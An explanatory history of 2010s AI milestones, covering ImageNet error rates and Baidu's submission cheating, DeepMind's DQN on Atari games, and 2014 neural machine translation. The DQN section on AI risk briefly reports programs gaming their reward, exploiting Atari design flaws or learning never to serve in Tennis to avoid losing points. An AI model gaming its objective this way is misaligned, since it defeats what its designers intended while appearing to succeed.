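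An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%. ImageNet (2015) announced the results on 10 December, three months before AlphaGo's match. Both February results had already beaten the human figure, though the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the residual network with doing so first. In the main text of the December paper, He and colleagues did not compare their results with human performance.

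### How much the lead was worth

Karpathy's 5.1% is an estimate from a sample of 1,500 images, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for an error rate p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.1 percentage points in his case. His error rate on the whole test set could plausibly have been anything from 4.0% to 6.2%. The margin for the machines is only about 0.13 points, because they were tested on all 100,000 images.

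| Result | Top-5 error | Lead over 5.1% | Lead in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, February | 4.94% | 0.16 points | 0.3 |
| Google, February | 4.82% | 0.28 points | 0.5 |
| Microsoft, December | 3.57% | 1.53 points | 2.7 |

Statisticians usually want a lead of about two standard errors before they rule out luck. Microsoft's February lead of 0.16 points corresponds to two or three of Karpathy's 1,500 images. To shrink his margin of error to that size, he would have had to label about 73,000 images, which at one a minute is some 1,200 hours of work. Scoring the new networks on the images he had already labelled would have taken much less work, because an unusually easy or hard sample would then have affected both him and the networks. The organisers had already compared him with GoogLeNet this way.

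The December result passes the test, but the test accounts only for luck in the choice of images, not for differences between people, and the two annotators differed by seven points. The contest entries also averaged six networks, whereas Karpathy worked alone. Microsoft's best single network in February had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, which was worse than his. The single 152-layer network had 4.49%, about one standard error better than Karpathy, so a single network had still not clearly beaten him by the end of the year.

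### Baidu's extra attempts

Companies were competing over tenths of a percentage point, so it mattered how often each one submitted results for testing. In mid-May 2015 Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, which would have beaten Google. On 19 May, ImageNet announced that one group had got round the limit of two submissions a week, and on 2 June it named Baidu. Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times since late November, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The rules allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

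The blog post *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015) explains that anyone who takes a test many times will sometimes score higher by luck. On 100,000 images, the luckiest of 200 equally good and unrelated programs would score about 0.2 percentage points above the average. Baidu's claimed lead over Google was 0.24 points. Luck would help variants of one program less, because they mostly succeed and fail on the same images, but a team can also gain by using the scores to decide which changes to keep.

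VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* reports that Baidu apologised in a note added to its research paper. Baidu also had to withdraw the claim, and Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) reports that it was banned from the contest for a year. Baidu at first called the matter an honest mistake. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu later found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that it dismissed a team member it did not name.

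### Better than people at what?

Kaiming He and colleagues did not claim that machines saw better than people in general. In the February paper, they warned that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are "trivial for humans". Their network got every test image right in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's errors by cause, and the two lists hardly overlap. The table leaves out some minor causes.

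| Cause of error | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusing similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooking a category on the list | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo with a colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

The 120 dog breeds therefore made the machines look much stronger. A network learned each breed from around 1,300 labelled photographs, while Karpathy had 13 on the screen and what he remembered from practice. If he had confused similar animals and plants only as often as GoogLeNet did, his error rate would have been about 3.7%, close to the December winner's. Sorting dogs by breed is a useful skill, but people who call a network "superhuman" at vision usually mean something broader.

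Machines had already matched people on narrower visual tasks. Kaiming He and his colleagues mention traffic signs, handwritten digits and faces. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace program was 97.35% accurate at telling whether two photographs showed the same person, against about 97.5% for people. The ImageNet claim was broader because the test had 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects.

Tests on ordinary photographs also fail to reveal a weakness in these networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that a network's answer could be changed almost at will by altering an image so slightly that a person would see no difference. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some that had a different number of layers or had been trained on different images,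 so the weakness was not limited to one network's particular weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. For example, a unit might sum all 150,528 numbers in an image, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction moves the sum by only about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel out. If the direction of each change matches the sign of the weight, the sum moves by about 15. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to produce adversarial examples quickly and add them to the training data, which also reduced a network's errors on ordinary handwritten digits. An error rate of 3.57% on unaltered photographs does not measure how well a network handles adversarial examples.

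### The labels were wrong too

The organisers found five wrong labels among 1,500 test images, which suggested an error rate of 0.3%. But when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

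Part of the gap arose because the organisers' workers only voted on a proposed label. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), researchers asked people to choose among several candidate labels for each object in 10,000 of the images, which is harder to do carelessly. Checking a label can also require expertise. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", and a non-expert would have no reason to object. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as an American sidewinder.

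The relabellers do not fully agree with one another either. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with the one from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) and found that they agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an estimate of about 20%.

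The single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the same validation images. If 12% of the labels are wrong, then for at least 7% of the images the network was marked correct because its five guesses included a wrong label. Some of those guesses were reasonable runners-up, such as a similar snake. But the training images came from the same process, so a network could also learn which labelling mistakes were likely, and it had far more examples to learn from than Karpathy did. A lead of 0.16 points is tiny compared with an effect of this size.

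Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people over a year-long experiment and accepted every label that fitted an image. Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, that person was still 4% more accurate than the best network. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way, the gap was about 10%, because only the networks' accuracy dropped. By this standard, computers had not caught up with a well-trained person in 2015.

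### Image recognition since then

The contest's winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task. Researchers still use the validation images, but many of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. Guo collected the 1,892 images on which 66 classifiers all disagreed with the official label. The label was wrong in 61% of the cases that the relabellers could decide, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. However, *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 analysis of the best models' errors, found that about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

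By 2026, EVA-02, the strongest specialised network that Volkov and colleagues tested, got its first guess right on 91.4% of the images with corrected labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 77.6%. But GPT-5.4 did better on single-object images whose original label the relabellers had overturned, with 46% against 36%. This suggests that some of the specialised network's advantage comes from learning ImageNet's quirks. Volkov and colleagues also concluded that such models now label images better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do best.

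Robustness has improved less evenly. Drawings and toys, which gave GoogLeNet trouble in 2014, still lower the accuracy of every model in the comparison, by about two points for GPT-5.4 and nearly ten for one specialised network. When Volkov and colleagues cropped the photographs tightly around each object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%, so it had relied heavily on the surroundings. Adversarial examples also remain a problem after more than a decade of work on defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

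## How did DeepMind's DQN learn to play Atari games?

DQN, short for deep Q-network, combined a convolutional network with reinforcement learning. It learned Atari games by trying joystick moves and estimating from experience which led to points. DeepMind announced it in December 2013, a month before Google bought the company, and published an improved version in *Nature* in February 2015. That version learned 49 games, and on 29 of them it scored at least 75% as high as a professional games tester.

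### Pixels in, joystick moves out

DeepMind ran the games on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that imitates an Atari 2600 console and lets a program work the controls. The screen has 210 × 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that the program received only the picture, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended, and a list of the available moves (between 4 and 18). It was not given the rules, a description of the objects on the screen, or access to the console's memory.

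DQN converts each picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels to save computing time. The pictures are square because Mnih and colleagues used the convolution code that Krizhevsky had written for AlexNet, which accepted only square images.

A single picture of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. DQN therefore stacks the last four pictures into one input of 28,224 numbers, which is enough to show motion. It picks a move on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. In 2013, the team used every third frame for Space Invaders, because the game's lasers blink in a rhythm that made them invisible on every fourth frame.

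*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2015 design of DQN's network as three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and one output for each move. That comes to about 1.7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 61 million. Each output estimates how much reward will follow if the program makes that move now, whereas AlexNet's outputs were probabilities of labels.

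### Q-learning

The estimate is called a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount, γ, which was 0.99 in DQN. The program made 15 decisions a second, so a point 69 decisions (4.6 seconds) away counted half as much as an immediate one. A program with correct Q-values could play well just by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

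Christopher Watkins set out Q-learning, a way of finding these values, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. It relies on a consistency rule. On average, the value of an action should equal the reward it brings immediately plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there.

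Suppose the ball in Breakout hits a brick, for a reward of 1. The network estimated the move's value at 2.5, and its highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 2.0. The right-hand side of the rule, which is the target, is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, so the estimate of 2.5 was 0.48 too low. Watkins's method keeps a table with an entry for every situation and action, and moves the entry part of the way towards the target. Moving it a tenth of the way would change 2.5 to 2.548.

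DQN uses a neural network because no table could hold every possible Atari screen. It treats 2.98 as the correct output, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which is half the squared difference, ½ × 0.48², or about 0.115. The same weights handle every screen, so one correction also changes the estimates for similar screens that have not yet appeared in play.

Of the 2.98, only the 1 is an observed reward. The rest comes from the network's own estimate of the rewards to come from the next screen, which may be wrong. But as training goes on, the estimates begin to reflect real rewards, first for the screen just before a brick breaks, then for the screen before that, and so on. This is how Q-learning handles rewards that arrive long after the moves that earned them.

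A program that always chose the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one, so DQN starts by moving entirely at random. In the 2013 version, the share of random moves falls to 10% over the first million frames and stays there.

### Keeping the learning stable

Combining Q-learning with a neural network had a bad reputation. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had used a small network and a similar method to reach a superhuman level at backgammon, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts were less successful. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the random dice rolls led the program to explore more positions. Others showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could keep growing instead of settling on stable values. Most of the field then turned to simpler,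 linear methods.

In the Breakout example, the estimates can keep rising because two successive screens look almost the same, so raising the estimate for one tends to raise it for the other. If both rise by 0.48, the first goes from 2.5 to its target of 2.98, but the second goes from 2 to 2.48, which raises the target to 1 + 0.99 × 2.48 = 3.46. The first estimate is still about 0.48 below its target. If this kept happening, the gap would shrink by only 1% a round and the first estimate would slowly rise to 50.5. If the second estimate rose even 2% more than the first each time, the gap would widen forever.

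The 2015 version of DQN reduced this problem with a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the next-screen estimates. The program updates the copy only once every 10,000 steps. Between updates, the target in the example stays at 2.98, so the main network's estimate has time to settle at that value.

Gradient descent works best on varied examples, but consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical. The program's current choices also affect what it learns from next. If moving left looks best, it goes left and then trains mostly on screens from the left-hand side, which can reinforce a mistake. DQN addresses these problems with experience replay. It stores each experience (the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation) in a memory of the latest million, about 18.5 hours of play, and trains on batches of 32 drawn from it at random. It trains on one batch for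 every four decisions, so it uses each experience about eight times on average.

Long-Ji Lin had already combined experience replay with Q-learning and a simple network in the early 1990s, though not with raw pixels. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that disabling replay in DQN "caused a severe deterioration in performance".

The last technique, reward clipping, allowed DQN to use the same settings for every game. Some games award single points and others thousands, and large rewards would have produced large, erratic changes to the weights. During training, DQN therefore counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This removed the difference between large and small rewards, so in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost worth at least 200 points counted the same as a 10-point pellet.

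Mnih and colleagues reported that none of their experiments diverged, but they gave no proof that these techniques would keep learning stable.

### Seven games in 2013

The 2013 paper covered seven games. The human scores are an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. The column for earlier programs gives the better score from two reinforcement-learning methods that relied on hand-designed features.

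| Game | Random moves | Earlier programs | DQN | Human expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, where quick reactions help a lot. On Seaquest, its score was about a sixteenth of the expert's. Mnih and colleagues wrote that Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders were harder because they require a long-term strategy.

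The comparison with earlier programs was more one-sided, with DQN doing better on all seven games. Those programs had considerable help, such as software that removed the background and treated each of the console's 128 colours separately, which came close to pointing out the objects for them. DQN had to learn to detect objects from the pixels. The paper claimed only six wins because it also compared DQN with an evolutionary method, which had a higher best score on Space Invaders.

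### Forty-nine games in 2015

By 2015 DeepMind had enlarged the network, added the target network and trained for much longer. To compare games with very different scoring, the team used the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and the professional tester at 100%:

100 × (program's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

In Breakout, random moves scored 1.7 on average, the tester scored 31.8 and DQN scored 401.2. DQN's normalised score is 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. The table uses DeepMind's figures, as reprinted in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021).

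| Game | Random moves | Tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,335 | 328.3 | 6% |
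| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

High percentages can be misleading. DQN scored 2,539% in Video Pinball largely because the human tester barely beat random play. In Tennis, it scored 143% because it lost, on average, by less than the tester did.

DeepMind counted 75% or more as human level, and DQN reached it on 29 of the 49 games. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI*, a sceptical blog post from 2015, asked why the threshold wasn't 100%, and correctly pointed out that DQN would then fall short on more than half the games, since it beat the tester on 23. The post also noted that in four of DQN's six best games, a simple linear program had already done much better than the tester, so those games are weak evidence for deep learning in particular. The comparison with earlier reinforcement learners over the whole set is better evidence, since DQN beat the best of them on 43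 games.

Montezuma's Revenge was DQN's clearest failure. The player explores an underground maze of ladders, traps and locked doors. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* that in games of this kind a player may need hundreds of actions before the first reward. Until a reward arrives, Q-learning has nothing to spread backwards to earlier moves, and DQN could find one only by chance. Ten particular moves in a row, each chosen at random from 18, come up about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Many different routes lead to the first reward, which improves the odds, but not nearly enough for random play to find it reliably.

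A person looking at the same screen sees a key and a ladder and has a fair idea what to do, but DQN started with no such knowledge. It also did badly at Ms. Pac-Man, and at Frostbite, where the player has to collect blocks of ice, build an igloo and get inside it.

### Weeks of training, not hours

DQN took 12 to 14 days to train on a single game using a graphics processor, as Nair and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in July 2015. Some accounts made it sound much faster. Gibney (2015) reported in a *Nature* news story, *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, that DQN mastered its games after "several hours on each". Russell also spoke of it learning in a matter of hours.

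DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play at the normal 60 frames a second. The emulator ran at roughly three times that speed. Daley and Amato put the total for all 49 games at about 5.2 years of play. The professional tester had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 450 times as much practice.

Reporters could have got the length of training right at the time. Mnih said at DeepMind's news conference that the learning took several weeks. *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* (Jacobson, 2015) quoted no figure in hours, and *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* (Choi) correctly gave about two weeks per game.

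Training later got faster. Nair and colleagues ran 100 copies of the game in parallel and, on most games, matched DQN's performance in about a tenth of the time. By 2021 Daley and Amato could train on 200 million frames in nine hours on one desktop computer. The computing time was now "a matter of hours", but the program still needed 38 days' worth of play.

DeepMind used one algorithm with the same settings for all 49 games, but it trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. Another common claim, that one program learned to play 49 games, is therefore half right. A network that had mastered Breakout was no better than a new one at learning Pong. Hassabis said so at the news conference, and added that even toddlers can carry what they learn from one situation to another.

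### How good was the human?

The human standard was not very high. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, called it a beginner's level and compared it with the world records for 58 games. The median record was about 4,400% on the human-normalised scale. Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which would suggest superhuman play. Measured against the records, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record on only two games.

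World records, however, are a harsh standard. Players set many of them over several hours, whereas researchers often stop a program after 30 minutes. In games where a program never dies, its score mostly reflects how long it is allowed to play. A record is a fair test of whether a program is better than every human, but DeepMind had claimed only that DQN was comparable to a professional tester.

Even that comparison depended on how the person happened to play. The human score for Space Invaders was 3,690 in the 2013 paper but 1,652 in the 2015 paper. DQN's 1,976 beats the later figure but is just over half the earlier one. In Pong the change went against DeepMind, as the human score rose from −3 to 9.3. The two papers may also have measured the human scores under different conditions.

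Training also involves luck, and DeepMind's published score for each game came from one training run. When Daley and Amato trained their faster version on all 49 games, it reached human level on 33. It scored 2,607 on Frostbite, compared with DQN's 328, but only 1,124 on Space Invaders, below the human tester's score. They attribute some of the improvement to playing several copies of a game at once, but DQN's count of 29 human-level games could still easily have been a few higher or lower.

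The suspicion that DQN was memorising sequences of moves turned out to be mostly unfounded. A program could in principle get a high score this way, because the emulator has no randomness of its own. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend a test in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous move at random. This badly hurts programs that rely on memorised sequences, but earlier work had found that DQN holds up well. DeepMind's own tests had also started games from varied positions and made the program choose some moves at random.

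### What later systems achieved

DeepMind's Agent57 (March 2020) was the first program to beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57. Badia and colleagues gave it an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations so that it would keep exploring when the score stayed at zero, as in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. A separate part of the program adjusted the weight given to novelty and to distant rewards.

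Distant rewards matter most in Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run. Agent57 could use a discount factor of up to 0.9999, which halves the value of a reward nearly eight minutes away, whereas DQN's halved the value of one only 4.6 seconds away. Agent57 beat the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to do so on Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play.

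Learning became more efficient later. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reported a score of 41,049 on Alien after 200 million frames, the same amount of play DQN had when it scored 3,069. Agent57 had scored only 3,094 after a billion frames. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that even programs that beat the standard human score on every game were still far from superhuman, and called for comparing them with human world records.

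Researchers are still working on the games that DQN played badly. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes a program that discovers reusable skills, such as crossing a room, and can choose a whole skill as a single move. The program set a new record among those that learn from one continuous stream of play, with some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Like DQN, it uses experience replay and a target network.

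Programs trained on a single game still tend to outperform models that can play many. *AtariBench* (2026) tested general-purpose image-and-text models on 30 seconds of play. Single-game programs came first on 14 of the 16 games where the comparison was possible.

### Why DQN mattered to people worried about AI risk

DQN was more general than well-known earlier game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, whereas DeepMind used the same method for boxing, car racing and shooting games. Nathan Sprague, a machine-learning researcher who had built his own version of DQN, told Gibney it was "surprising and pretty impressive" that one system could learn several games without adjustments. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, called the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning "a big deal".

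DQN's generality mattered because the argument about superintelligence concerns machines that can pursue goals in many settings. A learning method that works on dozens of unrelated tasks does more to make such a machine seem closer than a better chess program does, even if each task needs its own network.

DQN had very little built-in knowledge. Hassabis told Choi that programmers had put chess knowledge into Deep Blue, whereas with a system like DQN they "don't have to know the solution themselves". In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and destroy the bricks from the back. Jacobson reports that the research team hadn't thought of this strategy. This matters for AI risk because designers who don't know the solution may not foresee how the system will behave.

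Nobody told DQN what a ball or a brick was, but "no built-in knowledge" was still a slight exaggeration. Its convolutional design contained some assumptions about images. As Toromanoff and colleagues point out, DQN also used only the moves that had an effect in each game, and its training treated the loss of one life as the end of the game, which teaches a program to avoid losing lives.

The third striking feature of DQN was its indifference to everything except the score. It estimated the future reward for each possible action and took the action with the highest estimate, so anything that didn't affect the score had no influence on its choices. This was a very small-scale version of the indifference that Yudkowsky and colleagues had expected of a superintelligence.

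In Breakout, the tunnel looked clever because it raised the score in a way that fit what the designers wanted. But programs can also improve their scores in ways the designers didn't intend. Mnih and colleagues noted that an earlier program, which evolved its strategies by trial and error, had exploited design flaws in several Atari games. In Tennis, where a beginner loses far more points than it wins, Toromanoff and colleagues describe programs that learn never to serve, which avoids losing points without playing the game.

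DQN gave no evidence for the more alarming steps in the argument, such as a machine deceiving people or resisting being switched off. It had no information about anything beyond the screen, and rewards more than a few seconds away had little effect on its choices. FastML's post, a reply to warnings about AI from Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, used DQN as one of two main examples of how limited the technology still was.

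Hassabis told reporters in February 2015 that DeepMind's ultimate goal was "smart, general purpose machines" and that DQN was "a first baby step" towards them. When Choi asked about the dangers, he agreed with Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that there were risks, but said the technology to worry about was "many many decades away".

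## How did neural networks learn to translate sentences in 2014?

In September 2014, researchers at Google and at the University of Montreal each published neural networks that translated whole English sentences into French. Google's system used one network to read the sentence into memory and a second to write the translation one word at a time. It narrowly beat a standard translation program, but not the best one. The Montreal system scored lower, but it introduced attention, a way of drawing on the most relevant source words while writing each new word. Attention later became the core of large language models, and its inventor says he did not foresee this.

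### Sentences of unequal length

AlexNet and DQN took inputs of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length. A translation may also have more or fewer words than the original, and its words may come in a different order. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French.

Most translation programs of the time were phrase-based. They looked up short phrases in a huge table of likely translations, then used a model of French to choose a combination that read naturally. Engineers tuned these and many other components separately.

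In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le replaced all of this with a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one sequence and writes another. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, had joined Google when it bought their company.

### How the network reads

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers, which it updates by combining them with each new word. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can read a sentence of any length.

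Recurrent networks are hard to train because backpropagation has to carry the gradient back through every word. As in a very deep network, the gradient can shrink at each step until the network barely learns from the start of the sentence. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces this problem. An LSTM stores information in cells and controls them with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word. The rule for updating a cell, as Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) give it in *Show and Tell*, is:

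new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × new information

Suppose a cell holds 0.8 to record that the subject of the sentence is plural. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell still holds 0.8 when the network reaches the verb, however many words later. The gradient also passes back through the cell without shrinking. If the forget gate switches to 0 and the input gate to 1, new information replaces the old. A third gate controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. The network learns from its errors when to open and close the gates.

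The first of Google's two LSTMs, the encoder, had four layers of 1,000 cells. It read the whole sentence and summarised it in 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. These numbers became the starting memory of the second LSTM, the decoder, which wrote the French translation.

The system had 384 million weights, about six times as many as AlexNet, but only 64 million were in the recurrent connections. Nearly all the rest converted words into numbers and back, for a vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. Sutskever and his colleagues trained it on 12 million pairs of sentences, which took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

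### How it writes

At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every French word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word and feeds it back into the decoder, which then calculates the probabilities for the next word. Every training sentence ends with a special marker, which the decoder also learns to produce. The translation ends when the program picks this marker, so nobody has to set the length in advance.

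The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the source sentence and the French words so far:

p(translation | source) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

Take the three-word sentence "I am hungry". A French speaker would normally say "j'ai faim", literally "I have hunger", which the program treats as the three words "j'", "ai" and "faim". The word-for-word version, "je suis affamé", is closer to "I am starving". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

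| Step | "je suis affamé" | "j'ai faim" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First word | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second word | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third word | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.31 |

A program that always took the most likely next word would start with "je" and miss the better translation. Google's program used beam search, which keeps several unfinished translations at once and drops the least likely. A beam of two is enough in this example because it keeps both openings, and by the third word "j'ai faim" is ahead by 0.324 to 0.225. The best results came from a beam of 12, although a beam of two gave most of the benefit.

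Choosing each word of the translation is in effect a classification problem with 80,000 categories. Training raises the probability of the correct word, just as AlexNet's training raised the probability of the correct label.

### Why it helped to read backwards

The network translated much better when it read the English sentence in reverse order and wrote the French in the normal order. Its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, fell from 5.8 to 4.7.

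Suppose an English sentence and its French translation each have 20 words, in matching order. If the network reads the English forwards, each word comes 20 steps before its French counterpart. If it reads the English backwards, the first word is only one step from its counterpart, the second is three steps away, and the last is 39. The average is still 20, but the short distances at the start make it easier for the network to learn to translate the first few words by gradient descent, and it can then build on them to learn the rest.

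Sutskever and colleagues considered this explanation likely but incomplete. They had expected reversal to improve the beginning of a translation and worsen the end, but translations of long sentences improved too.

### How good were the translations?

BLEU compares a program's translation with one by a person. It calculates the share of the program's single words that also appear in the human version, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, times 100, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

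If the human version is "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat", the matches are 5 of 6 words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four. The fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 is about 0.54, which gives a score of 54. One harmless change lowers the score by nearly half, so a score of 35 can still mean quite a good translation. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, in this case 3,003 sentences from news stories.

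| System | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| One Google network, reading forwards | 26.17 |
| One Google network, reading backwards | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five Google networks combined | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with Google's networks helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best system of 2014 | 37.0 |

Sutskever and his colleagues wrote that a purely neural system had never before beaten a phrase-based baseline on a large translation task. They needed five networks to do it, since a single one scored almost three points below the baseline. The baseline wasn't especially strong either. It came from Moses, a widely used translation program, and Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) report in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* that they obtained the same 33.3 with its default settings.

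Google's networks were also limited to the words in their vocabulary. When a news story named Ulrich Hackenberg, a member of Audi's board, the translation replaced his surname with a marker for an unknown word.

Some contemporaries slightly overrated the result. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) called the performance impressive and said its score of 34.81 matched the best published results from non-neural methods. In Google's own comparison, the best non-neural system scored about two points higher.

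### The trouble with long sentences

Kyunghyun Cho, a postdoctoral researcher in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, had been working on the same idea. Cho recalls in Super Data Science's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI* (2026) that when Bengio suggested machine translation to him in 2013, he replied that he knew nothing about it.

Cho and his colleagues published their encoder–decoder in June 2014, three months before Google's paper. It used a simpler recurrent unit than the LSTM, with two gates instead of three. At first they used it only to score the entries in Moses's phrase table, not to translate. This raised the BLEU score from 33.30 to 33.87, or to 34.64 when they added another neural network.

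The network did badly on its own. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) reported a score of 13.92 in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* and found that quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary, the network scored 27.03 and Moses scored 35.40.

One long test sentence was about balancing access to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network translated it into a grammatical French sentence about children's rights and a blood-collection company. Moses's translation was clumsy but kept the original subject.

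The researchers thought the fixed-size memory was probably the cause, since it might not have room for all the details of a long sentence. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) proposed one workaround, cutting long sentences into clauses and translating them separately.

Google's network did not have this trouble with long sentences. Its memory held eight times as many numbers as Montreal's, and it read the source sentence backwards. A larger network could therefore delay the problem until sentences were longer, but a laboratory training on one graphics processor needed a different solution.

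### Attention

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes an encoder that keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word, instead of compressing the whole sentence into one fixed-size list. The encoder reads the sentence once forwards and once backwards, so each word's list also reflects the words on either side.

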